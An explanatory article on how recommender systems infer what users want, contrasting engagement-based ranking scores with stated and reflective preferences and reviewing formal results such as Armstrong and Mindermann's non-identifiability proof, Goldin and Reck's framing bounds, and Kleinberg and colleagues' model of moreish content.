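# Estimating what users really want from recommender systems: stated, revealed and reflective preferences

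## What a recommender system observes, and three senses of preference

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a pool too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders order posts on Facebook, Instagram and X, suggest films on Netflix, choose the next song on streaming services and arrange stories in news apps. They grew out of collaborative filtering, a 1990s technique that guesses one person's tastes from the choices of people who behaved similarly. Unlike search engines, they usually work without a query (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*). Instead, they infer what a user wants mostly from a record of what she did before.

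A recommender system's record of what users do is large, detailed and easy to misread. People reply to posts that annoy them and finish videos they later wish they had skipped. They also describe their tastes in ways that don't match what they watch. Any estimate of what a user really wants has to start from what the system records and what it leaves out.

### One pass through a recommender

X, formerly Twitter, published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, which makes its feed a convenient example. Li and Gao (2026) describe the steps in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half from accounts she follows and the rest from elsewhere on the network. A simple statistical model removes some of them. A neural network then uses several thousand facts about the user, the author, the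 post and past behaviour to estimate, for each remaining post, the separate probabilities that she will reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video or react against the post. A formula combines these probabilities into a single ranking score for each post, and the feed shows the posts in order of score.

The platform then logs what the user does and uses the log in the next pass. In the version of the code that X released in January 2026, one component bases its predictions on the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Engagement here means any recorded behaviour towards an item, such as a click, like, reply, share or time spent viewing. An item is a post, video, film or song that the system can recommend.

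The log lacks a user's responses to most items, because she can respond only to items she was shown, that is, those to which she had exposure. According to Social Media Today, the average X user sees 20 to 30 posts a day, a tiny fraction of the candidates considered in even one pass. If she has never liked a post about beekeeping, she may find the subject boring, or she may never have been shown such a post. The platform can't distinguish these cases from the missing like unless it also records what it showed her.

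### The ranking score as a claim about wants

Instagram scores its feed in much the same way. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by engineers at Meta, write the score of a candidate as a weighted sum of predicted responses. With three responses it is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

where each p is a predicted response and each w is the weight the platform gives it. (The live Instagram formula also multiplies some groups of terms, which the paper sets aside.)

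X's 2023 weights included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose that two posts compete for the top of one user's feed, with these invented probabilities:

| | Reply | Repost | Like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, a barbed political remark | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| Post B, a striking photograph | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.415 | 0.330 |

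Post A scores 13.5 × 0.04 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.575 and ranks first, although the user is eight times as likely to like the photograph. In August 2026 X published new weights, and Li and Gao report that the reply weight had dropped to 5.0. With that reply weight and the other two weights unchanged, the photograph ranks first, even though the user's predicted reactions are the same in both columns. The order changes when the reply weight falls below about 8.2.

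Li and Gao distinguish predicting how a user will react from deciding how much each reaction counts. The platform can check its predictions against what the user does next, but how much a reaction counts is a judgment that no fact in the log can settle. A platform that gives replies a weight of 13.5 and likes a weight of 0.5 treats one reply as worth 27 likes. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian security news site's report on the August release, found that copying a post's link now counts 40 times as much as a like. If the feed is supposed to give people what they want, a platform that sets weights like these is making a claim about what people want.

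These claims can also be disputed. Li and Gao class a reply as a slow, thoughtful response, since the user has to read and compose something, and they suggest that X weighted replies heavily because effort is informative about quality. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) makes the opposite point, that a user may reply because the post made her angry. Both readings are surely right about some replies, but a single weight has to cover all of them.

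However, a platform can set the weights without anyone deciding how much a reply is worth. Chen and colleagues explain that at Instagram, an automated search tunes the weights to improve a few headline metrics, and engineers test each new term of the formula in a live randomised experiment. People still make a judgment when they choose the metrics. Chen and colleagues describe sessions and daily active users as the core measures of visits and retention, but a person may well open an app more often without getting more of what she wants from it.

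The same paper shows that a predicted response can depend largely on the viewer rather than the item. On Instagram, the predicted chance of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking (a correlation of 1 would mean that the two put cases in exactly the same order). Some people like posts constantly and others hardly ever, so a high predicted chance of a like often reflects the viewer's habits more than the post. Chen and colleagues still count habitual likes, since they are real engagement, but add a second term, with its own weight, for the amount by which a candidate's predicted response exceeds what the viewer, the item or the request would have produced anyway.

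### Explicit and implicit feedback

Clicks, pauses and viewing time are implicit feedback. The user produces them while doing something else, and the platform infers a preference from them. Ratings, survey answers and presses of a "not interested" button are explicit feedback, in which the user deliberately gives an opinion. A like has features of both. Milli and colleagues consider it better evidence of value than a click, because the user chose to express approval. But platforms log and predict likes just as they do clicks, so likes belong with engagement.

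Implicit feedback has largely replaced ratings. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) reports that industry has widely dropped systems that use ratings because they predict user behaviour less well. This finding warrants some caution, because judging a signal by how well it predicts behaviour gives past behaviour an obvious advantage. A rating that captured something behaviour misses would score worse on that test for doing so.

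The score can still include explicit feedback. In *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram*, Clegg, writing as Meta's president of global affairs, gives sharing as an example of a behaviour that often indicates interest. He concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value, and says that Meta combines predictions of behaviour with others that draw on user surveys. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that Twitter's 2023 formula gave a high weight to the predicted probability of negative feedback such as "not interested in this tweet". In such a formula, the user's judgement is one more predicted response, and the platform still decides how much weight it gets.

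Asking people what they want doesn't measure their preferences cleanly either. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) warns against treating a rating as one well-defined quantity that reflects a person's true degree of preference. The same viewer may rate the same film differently depending on the wording of the question, her mood, the reference points on the screen and how long ago she watched it. Answering questions also takes time and patience. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes techniques that estimate how much an answer would improve the recommendations and weigh that gain against the burden of asking. It adds that most preferences depend on context, such as place, company and mood, so an honest answer given on a Sunday afternoon may not predict what the user wants on Tuesday night.

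### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

A woman opens a video app in bed at eleven. The home screen shows short comedy clips and a documentary about the deep sea. She taps a clip, then another, and puts the phone down at half past one. When the app prompts her for ratings, she gives documentaries five stars and clips three. In the morning she is tired and wishes she had stopped at midnight.

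Her revealed preference is what her behavior suggests she wants, which is clips over documentaries by a wide margin. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces this idea to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 work, in which choosing one option over another indicates a preference for it. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, which is documentaries over clips. The same paper lists the standard worries about each: people don't choose fully rationally, and when asked, they may misreport their preferences or be influenced by the wording of the question.

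Her reflective preference is what she would want after informed deliberation, taking into account how she views her own impulses. Authors use different terms for this. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines "considered" preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses "ideal" preferences for what people would desire if they were rational and informed. Both definitions describe hypothetical preferences, which no log or questionnaire records directly.

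The woman's reflective preference may not be the same as her stated one. She may be content with an hour of comedy before sleep and not want a documentary that late. She gave the film five stars to say how good it was, not what should come next at 12:40. She regrets the length of the session, but the ranking score has no term for that because it only compares items, and stopping is not one of them. Weighting viewing time heavily gives her more clips, and weighting ratings more heavily gives her documentaries that she scrolls past. Her regret in the morning is better evidence of how long she wants to watch than either viewing time or ratings, though it too is a report from one moment, when she is short of sleep.

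Similarly, many social media users complain about the heated tone of online argument but keep engaging with it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* suggests that they may underestimate the cumulative harm, lack a decent alternative or give in to impulse. These explanations call for different remedies (information, better options, help with self-control), but the clicks look the same in each case. Li connects such cases to the attitude-behaviour gap, which psychologists have studied since the 1930s, and adds that circumstances can keep people acting in ways that do not match their values.

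Sometimes a platform has reason to distrust a stated preference. Stray and colleagues raise the case of a user who asks for dieting videos when the platform could infer that she has an eating disorder. They ask whether the platform is allowed, or even obliged, to override her request if research shows that such videos make people in her position worse, and they leave the question open. The case shows why reflective preference is a tempting but dangerous standard, since anyone who claims to know what a user would want on reflection can use that claim to justify overruling what she says.

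### What a bounded setting makes possible

Most attempts to learn what people want from what they do are limited by how few choices they can observe. A person picks a career once or twice, from options no observer can list, and no one can assign careers by lottery to see what happens. A feed user, by contrast, makes small choices every day, often dozens of them, and Chen and colleagues could compute their correlation for likes on about 2.9 million records. The platform logs which items it showed, so its data include what the user passed over as well as what she chose. It can also run randomised experiments. At Instagram, engineers can ship a change to the scoring formula in hours and undo it as quickly, so they can give two groups of users different feeds and compare the results. Platforms can therefore measure disagreements between what users do, what they say and what they conclude on reflection,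 which is rarely possible elsewhere.

The drawback is that the method captures only wants that take the form of a choice between items, so even an accurate estimate of a user's preferences among posts leaves out her wider concerns and other people's interests. She may care about a calmer public debate or the survival of local journalism, but she cannot express that by choosing between two posts. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* argues that such societal values rarely appear as discrete choices that a recommender could observe. It adds that optimising for each person's short-run engagement can produce collective results that most users would have rejected in advance. Stray and colleagues extend the list to privacy, safety and free expression, and to the interests of people who are not making the choices, including content creators and people who never use the platform.

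### The case against behaviour alone

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, an early statement of the problem presented at the field's main conference, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) described "behaviorism" as the dominant way of building and judging recommenders. By this they meant that practitioners favoured implicit feedback over ratings, ran A/B tests (live comparisons of two versions of a service) that counted user activity where surveys might have captured experience, and ignored what users said when it disagreed with what they did. They acknowledged that behavioural data is plentiful and predicts future behaviour very well. They also cited Xavier Amatriain's view, based on his experience at Netflix and elsewhere, that implicit signals beat explicit ones "almost always", but they were interested in the exceptions.

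Ekstrand and Willemsen also argue that a metric such as click-through rate already reflects a view of what makes a recommendation good, so designers have to choose whose values the system is built on and whether those values are open to discussion. When they wrote, Twitter had recently moved from a chronological to an algorithmic timeline, angering a vocal group of users who complained that the company did not understand how they used the service. Ekstrand and Willemsen wondered whether users who felt heard would have reacted better to the change.

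The practical part of the paper's argument relies on an example from Neil Hunt of Netflix, who had spoken at the same conference two years earlier. Netflix's key metric was users watching films, which cannot distinguish a person who gets value from the service from one who is addicted to it. The paper also lists tasks for which past behaviour is clearly the wrong guide: eating healthier food, using less energy, getting through a to-do list in a sensible order, and cutting down on posts one reads only to be annoyed. In each case the user wants help to behave differently, but a system that extrapolates from her past behaviour will keep her in her old habits.

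They proposed letting users say what they want at every stage, from designing the application and choosing the algorithm to running the feed and evaluating it. The paper is a four-page position piece with no experiment, and it offers little evidence that listening to users improves recommendations. The clearest case is a news recommender called Buzzr, which produced more useful suggestions when it drew on the feeds a user had subscribed to than when it searched a broader pool. The paper doesn't measure how often explicit input would help or by how much. Those questions are left to later work, including the surveys that platforms now run.

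The paper's most lasting contribution is a short passage on what to conclude when a user says one thing and does another. Perhaps she does not understand her own desires, in which case the system should ignore what she says and follow her behaviour. Or perhaps she is unhappy with her behaviour and would like to change it, in which case following it makes matters worse. The passage leaves out other explanations, such as that she answered a badly worded question or chose the best of a poor selection. But even the first two are hard to tell apart. The woman with the clips leaves the same history of taps and viewing minutes whether she gave documentaries five stars to keep up an image or because she wanted to watch more of them, and a longer history of the same kind would not help the platform tell which. This problem can also be stated formally.

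## Why choices alone do not identify preferences

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Whether choices identify preferences depends on the assumptions, and the oldest set comes from economics.

### Samuelson's condition

Economists in the 1930s wanted to stop assuming that people maximise a measurable quantity of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hicks and Allen argued in 1934 for dropping measurable utility but still thought of preferences as real mental evaluations. Samuelson instead started from choices and required only that they be consistent. His condition, now known as the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, is that a person who picks x when she could have had y never picks y when she could have had x.

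Suppose a video app offers a comedy clip, a documentary and a news report, and a user picks the clip. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, she can't pick the documentary from any other screen that also offers the clip. If she picks exactly one item from every possible pair and trio and never violates the axiom, a single ranking from best to worst reproduces all her choices. The app can then use the ranking to predict what she will pick from any selection of those items, but the ranking doesn't show how much more she likes one item than another.

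The axiom is harder to apply to a feed than to a shop. A user's choices may look inconsistent only because the feed never showed her the item she usually picks. Consistent choices also don't prove that the ranking inferred from them describes what she wants. A user who taps comedy clips every night and regrets it every morning still satisfies the axiom.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how far this gap extends. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that works backwards from behaviour to the goals behind it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much she wants it, and a planner p, which turns those wants into acts. The planner contains all her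 skill, bias and weakness of will. Together they produce her policy π, meaning what she does in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann then give the observer every advantage. It knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so no further observation of her behaviour can teach it anything. They prove that any reward function whatever still fits, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and simply outputs π. The proof takes one line. Applied to the woman with the clips, the result allows all of these accounts:

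| Account | What she wants (R) | How she acts (p) |
|---|---|---|
| She gets exactly what she wants | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Ignores her wants and taps as she does |
| She always defeats herself | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
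| She wants some comedy and then sleep | High for a short session, low for a long one | Plans well until she is tired, then keeps tapping |

All four accounts predict the same taps. The account in which she gets exactly what she wants is revealed preference taken literally. Most people would find the account about comedy and sleep more believable, but they would be relying on knowledge about people that isn't in her record.

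Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three odd accounts in the table, although it usually helps scientists choose between explanations that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter than the policy's own description. The three odd accounts add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are about as short as any explanation can be.

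Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour also doesn't reliably distinguish what she wants from the exact opposite. If we take her true planner and reward function, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the predicted behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true account is a single character, but they hold in any language that expresses such basic operations briefly.

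Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the true account is much longer than the odd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour a wrong answer. They argue for this but don't prove it. One of their examples is anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes how much she will pay for something. A full account of her planner has to include the size of this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If they are wrong about the length, the true account would be only as simple as the odd ones, and a preference for simplicity still couldn't identify it.

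### Assumptions that would settle it

People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake. Several kinds of normative assumption would make it possible to identify preferences from choices, and a recommender can test parts of each.

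The most common assumption is noisy rationality, which holds that people usually pick what they value most but make random errors. In the standard version, the probability of picking an item is proportional to the exponential of its value. If a user picks clips twice as often as documentaries from the same screen, the clip's value exceeds the documentary's by ln 2, or about 0.69. A platform can test the assumption by adding a news report to the screen or rearranging the tiles, since neither should change the two-to-one ratio. If the ratio does change, the assumption is false. An unchanged ratio is equally consistent with the sign-reversed account, in which people usually pick what they value least, so it shows only that the numbers predict the user's choices well, not that they measure what she wants.

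A platform can also assume a particular bias, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate its strength along with the person's preferences. Models that split a user into an impulsive and a deliberate system do something similar. For example, the platform could compare what a user picks for tonight with what she queues for tomorrow. A reversal between the two would be evidence of the bias, but someone would still have to decide which choice better reflects what she wants.

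Another option is to look beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker with a very strong hand, and she calls when Bob bets confidently. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same call. Someone who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or reading Bob's face could tell the motives apart, provided they knew what those mental steps meant.

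Armstrong made this the basis of a research agenda in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the right assumptions and the AI does most of the inferring. It starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes in her head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. The system would elicit these with short hypothetical questions that don't put her in an unusual state of mind, weight each preference by how strongly she holds it, put the weights on a common scale and add them up.

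The woman also has preferences about her preferences, and these change the weights. Suppose that at midnight her wish for another clip has weight 3 and her wish to be rested has weight 2 (the numbers are invented), so the weights favor the clip. If she also wishes she cared more about sleep, that might raise the second weight to 4, which would favor stopping. A weaker wish might raise it only to 2.5, which would still favor the clip. Armstrong does not let higher-order preferences override the others automatically, which is sensible because people hold many of their ideals half-heartedly.

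This avoids the impossibility result because a mental comparison is not behaviour. But counting these comparisons as preferences is a normative assumption, as Armstrong acknowledges. The common scale is a further choice, and in the example it decides the outcome. A question may also create the preference it was meant to discover, and a platform that profits from certain answers has a reason to ask leading questions. The procedure is far from ready for use. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies it to a simple invented agent with contradictory preferences, and even that exercise suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

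### The economists' reply

Economists faced a more practical version of the problem because people's choices change with the order of a list or with which option is the default, which breaks Samuelson's axiom even when their wants presumably stay the same. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) relies only on choices that don't conflict. Its criterion ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she picks news over sport under every layout, the criterion ranks news as better for her, but if the layout changes her choice, it ranks neither above the other. Under weak assumptions these rankings never form a cycle, and Bernheim and Rangel show that no other criterion can rank more pairs without overruling some choice.

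To draw more conclusions, they allow an analyst to disqualify choices made under bad conditions, such as when someone misunderstood the options, and apply the criterion to the rest. If the app discards everything the woman tapped after midnight, her earlier choices may yield a ranking. The reason for discarding those taps can't come from the taps themselves, so this too is a normative assumption, though one open to inspection. Bernheim defends basing welfare directly on choice, arguing that attempts to infer or measure well-being have serious conceptual difficulties of their own.

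Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that analysts usually see each person choose under only one layout, so they can't tell whose choices are consistent. The consistency criterion also doesn't reveal the preferences of people who are swayed by the layout, who are often the ones a designer most wants to know about. Goldin and Reck's method works with groups. They use "frame" for any feature of the presentation that affects choices but not preferences, and they assume that people whose choice does not depend on the frame choose what they prefer.

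Suppose an app randomly gives users one of two home screens. With news at the top, 70% choose news over entertainment. With entertainment at the top, 40% do. Suppose also that position only ever pulls people towards the top item. Anyone who chose news with entertainment at the top would have chosen it on the other screen too, so 40% of users always choose news. The 30% who passed over news when it was at the top never choose it. The layout sways the remaining 30%. The consistent users make up 70% of the total, and the share of them who prefer news is

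0.40 / (0.40 + 0.30) = 57%

The app could calculate this without showing anyone both screens. The share of the whole population that prefers news depends on the swayed 30%, whose choices don't show whether they prefer it. That share is 40% if none of them do and 70% if all of them do.

The result is much weaker if some users are contrarians who avoid whatever is at the top. Let d be their share. Then 40% − d of users always choose news and 30% − d never do, so the share who prefer news lies between 40% − d and 70% + d. The data allow d to be as high as 30%, so the range could be as wide as 10% to 100%. Even if most users chose news on both screens, say 70% on one and 55% on the other, a majority could still prefer entertainment.

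A recommender is well placed to check some of what the method requires:

| Assumption | In the news example | What the platform can check |
|---|---|---|
| The frame does not alter preferences | Moving news to the top doesn't make people want it more | Little directly; it can look for signs that users treat position as advice |
| Assignment is unrelated to preferences | News lovers are no likelier to get the news-first screen | It can guarantee this by randomising |
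| The frame pulls everyone the same way | There are no contrarians | It can disprove this if any group chooses news less when news is at the top |
| Consistent people choose what they prefer | Users who pick entertainment on both screens really prefer it | Choices alone cannot test it |

A platform could also show the same person both screens on different days to see whether she chooses consistently, although Goldin and Reck caution that the order in which people see the frames can affect what they choose. The assumption that consistent choices reveal preferences matters most for reflective preferences. Someone who taps comedy at midnight wherever it appears is consistent, so the method counts her as preferring comedy. It corrects for the layout but not for her self-control problem.

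Goldin and Reck tried the method on data from a large American health care and insurance firm, which began enrolling new employees in its pension plan by default in April 1998. Participation was 49% when employees had to opt in and 86% when they had to opt out. If the default never led anyone to choose the opposite option, 63% of employees would have made the same choice under either default, and 78% of those preferred to be in the plan. The share of all employees who preferred to be in the plan was between 49% and 86%.

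Narrowing that range requires assumptions about the employees swayed by the default. If they wanted the same things as consistent employees, 78% of them would prefer enrolment. But groups in which more employees chose consistently also showed more support for the plan, which makes that assumption doubtful. Matching employees on pay, age, sex and race lowered the estimate to 71%, and a model in which people stick with the default when they have little at stake lowered it to 56%. All three estimates use the same data, so a single figure for what swayed users want is hard to trust unless the assumption behind it is stated.

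Goldin and Reck suggest experiments that vary how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, such as by changing the time pressure they face. In an invented example about data privacy, such a change raises the share of people who choose consistently from 75% to 95%. The share who consistently allow a company to use their data rises from 40% to 45%, so only a quarter of the newly consistent people want to allow it, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start. A platform could easily run such a test on its recommender, for example by giving some users a less cluttered screen, but it would still learn only about the users whom the change affected.

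### The inversion problem

Layout is only one reason that choices and wants diverge. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the general case, in which a designer's goal involves a mental state but the data contain only behaviour, so someone has to infer the mental state from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where a submarine's crew can turn the return times of sound waves into distances because physics describes how sound travels through water. Without the physics, collecting more return times would not help the crew work out the distances.

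Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a smart pantry that restocks whatever its owner eats. The owner likes Doritos too much, so he limits himself to small bags. Because he finishes them quickly, the pantry starts ordering large ones. It gets better at predicting what he will eat, but he is worse off. They think social media feeds do much the same with emotionally charged posts. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) make the same diagnosis in *Human bias in algorithm design*, but the two papers share several authors, so this is hardly independent support.

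Reweighting the ranking score does not solve the problem by itself. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish inversion from balancing several objectives, since a platform can balance clicks against replies carefully even if neither measures what users want. Observing several kinds of behaviour does help, though, because some are more automatic than others. Clicking on an article takes less thought than reading it to the end, so where the two diverge, a platform has reason to suspect that clicks are misleading. It could then estimate how bias falls as behaviour becomes more deliberate. But it never observes fully deliberate choice, so it needs a mathematical model of the psychology to extend the estimate that far. Kleinberg and colleagues say that such models mostly don't exist yet.

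They also suggest surveying a small sample and applying the results to similar users. If 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can treat the two groups differently without surveying every owner. Even a rough estimate is useful. Search engines improved once researchers had measured people's tendency to click on results near the top regardless of quality, without reconstructing a searcher's whole state of mind. Kleinberg and colleagues would accept a range, much like Goldin and Reck's 40% to 70%, instead of a single figure for what someone wants.

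Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this programme. Psychology can supply a planner, but only after someone has decided which acts are mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that reflective preferences are the right target, citing people's own admissions that they sometimes eat what is bad for them. This assumption is reasonable, but they also note that automatic responses are sometimes better than considered ones.

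### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong thing to look for. In their view, a ranking of options leaves out the values that explain it, and a person may hold values that she can't trade off on a single scale. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. A news feed, for example, might be held to standards like those of a good editor, regardless of what its readers click.

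Part of the objection depends on what counts as a preference. Goldin and Reck mean only how far each option furthers a person's objectives, "whatever those may be", which leaves room for any values at all. But they also assume that she always ranks one option above the other, and someone torn between keeping up with the news and protecting her peace of mind may have no such ranking. Armstrong answers that opposed values usually allow a compromise, which can be found by weighting the values and adding them. This is more convincing for choosing what to watch in the evening than for a conflict between duties. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can measure true preferences, but defend inversion as an improvement on treating every click as a preference.

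The proposed alternative also requires estimation. People negotiating a standard for a news feed have to say what they want from it, and what they say may differ from what they do. Even if they agreed that the feed should stop playing videos automatically after midnight, it would still have to choose between the clip and the documentary at ten in the evening.

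## A formal model of users who stay longer than they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model of the kind that inversion requires. It addresses the narrow question of whether someone who spends longer on a platform has got more out of it. They assume that the people who run the platform want only to make users happy, so greed plays no part in the results. These people can still make users worse off, because they observe only how long users stay.

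### One session, item by item

A user looks at a stream of items, one after another. The model splits her into system 2, which is deliberate and looks ahead, and system 1, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Four numbers describe her session:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| v | Value | What an item is worth to system 2, on average, while she still wants more |
| W | Outside option | What she would get by spending the same time on something else, such as sleep |
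| q | Span | The probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more |
| p | Moreishness | The probability that an item hooks system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave |

The session has a wanted part and an unwanted part. In the wanted part, each item brings her v and costs her W. After each item there is a probability of 1 − q that she has had enough. (One sentence in the paper gives this probability as q, but that is a misprint, and the paper's formulas use 1 − q.) Let L be the expected number of wanted items. She sees one for certain, and with probability q she is then back where she started:

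L = 1 + qL, so L = 1/(1 − q)

Each of these items is worth v − W to her after subtracting the value of her time, so the part she wants is worth (v − W)/(1 − q) in total.

Once she has had enough, further items bring her nothing and still cost W each. She would leave if she stopped to think, but she stops to think only when an item fails to hook system 1. Let M be the expected number of unwanted items. With probability p the last item hooked her, so she sees another and faces the same risk again:

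M = p(1 + M), so M = p/(1 − p)

The unwanted part therefore costs her pW/(1 − p). Adding the two parts gives

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

These formulas apply only if she opens the app. System 2 decides whether she does, with an accurate idea of how the session is likely to go. If her expected utility is negative, she stays away and both quantities are zero.

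Suppose that W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, and the platform's content gradually becomes more moreish:

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user wants none of the extra viewing, and each extra item lowers her utility by 1. In the platform's data, her sessions double in length and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

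### The same sessions, with different value

If nothing hooks system 1 (p = 0), but the content holds her deliberate interest for longer (q = 8/9), the average session is again 9 items, but her utility is 9. We can call this the documentary feed and the one with p = 0.8 and q = 0.8 the clip feed. A platform that compares average session lengths can't tell them apart, although the documentary feed is worth nine times as much to her.

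A platform that trusted the model could tell these two feeds apart by looking at more than their average session length. Only 4% of sessions on the clip feed end after a single item, compared with 11% on the documentary feed, and session lengths vary less on the clip feed (a variance of 40 against 72). But this doesn't work in general, because swapping the values of p and q leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged.

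For example, let v = 4. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, the average session is 6 items and her utility is 14. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, session lengths have the same distribution, but her utility is 2. The platform can't tell the two cases apart from session lengths, however many sessions it logs. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result relied on placing no restrictions on how a person turns wants into acts. This model specifies almost all of that process, and session lengths still don't identify her utility.

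### The content manifold

A platform can change p, q and v only indirectly, by varying the topics in a feed, the length of its videos or the share of posts from strangers. Each mixture has a moreishness, span and value that the platform doesn't observe. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations it can reach the content manifold. They compare manifolds to kinds of food. A cook can vary a salad or a bag of crisps in many ways, but the most tempting salad is still quite different from the most tempting crisps. A platform that tests changes and keeps the ones that lengthen sessions is moving across its manifold, and whether users gain depends on the direction it moves.

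Three examples show what can happen. In each, the platform turns a single dial, z.

Suppose first that the dial controls quality, so that p stays at 0 while q and v both rise by z. If q starts at 0.8 and v at 2, raising z from 0 to 0.1 lengthens the average session from 5 items to 10 and increases utility from 5 to 11. A platform that maximises session length therefore serves the user well here.

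If the dial controls only moreishness, the result is the earlier table, in which p rises and nothing else changes. By the paper's Proposition 3.1, the setting with the longest sessions gives the user a utility of exactly zero. As long as she gets anything from her visits, a little more moreishness will lengthen them, so the platform keeps turning the dial up until she is about to leave. Small turns lengthen sessions, just as they would with a quality dial, so the platform's test results look the same in both cases.

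The more realistic dial raises moreishness and value together, since a funnier clip is more enjoyable and also makes it harder to stop watching. Here p = z and v = v₀ + αz, where z is the dial setting, v₀ is the starting value and α is how fast value rises. With q = 0.8, v₀ = 2 and α = 0.8, the user's utility rises from 5 at z = 0 to 6 at z = 0.5, where the average session is 6 items. It then falls, reaching zero when z is about 0.90 and the average session is 13.6 items. Lengthening sessions therefore benefits the user only until z reaches 0.5, and a platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell when it has passed that point.

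According to Proposition 3.2, which generalises this example, the best setting for the user lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the setting with the longest sessions again leaves her with nothing. The claim about the best setting is too strong, because the proof shows that it holds only if α is greater than W(1 − q), which is 0.2 here. If value rises more slowly than that, the user is best off with no moreishness at all.

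Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that, on any manifold, the content with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is more moreish, or if it has more span and less value. The second case can arise even when the user always acts on her considered preferences. Suppose that W = 1 and p = 0, and a user wants to fix a tap. A concise tutorial with v = 4 and q = 0.5 takes her 2 items on average and is worth 6. A padded series with v = 2 and q = 0.8 takes 5 items on average and is worth 5. The platform would pick the padded series because it keeps her longer.

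Conversely, maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.1, every item's average value is within 0.1 of 2, and sessions on the best feed average 5 items. The paper's bound then limits the user's loss to about 1.2 units of utility. But a platform can't tell from session lengths whether its content meets these conditions.

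The model also leaves open which way platforms tend to move in practice. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that they drift towards system 1 because fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgments, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns them best. This is plausible, but it comes from a position paper with no new data, and reactions that are easy to predict don't necessarily keep people scrolling.

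### Data that would separate the cases

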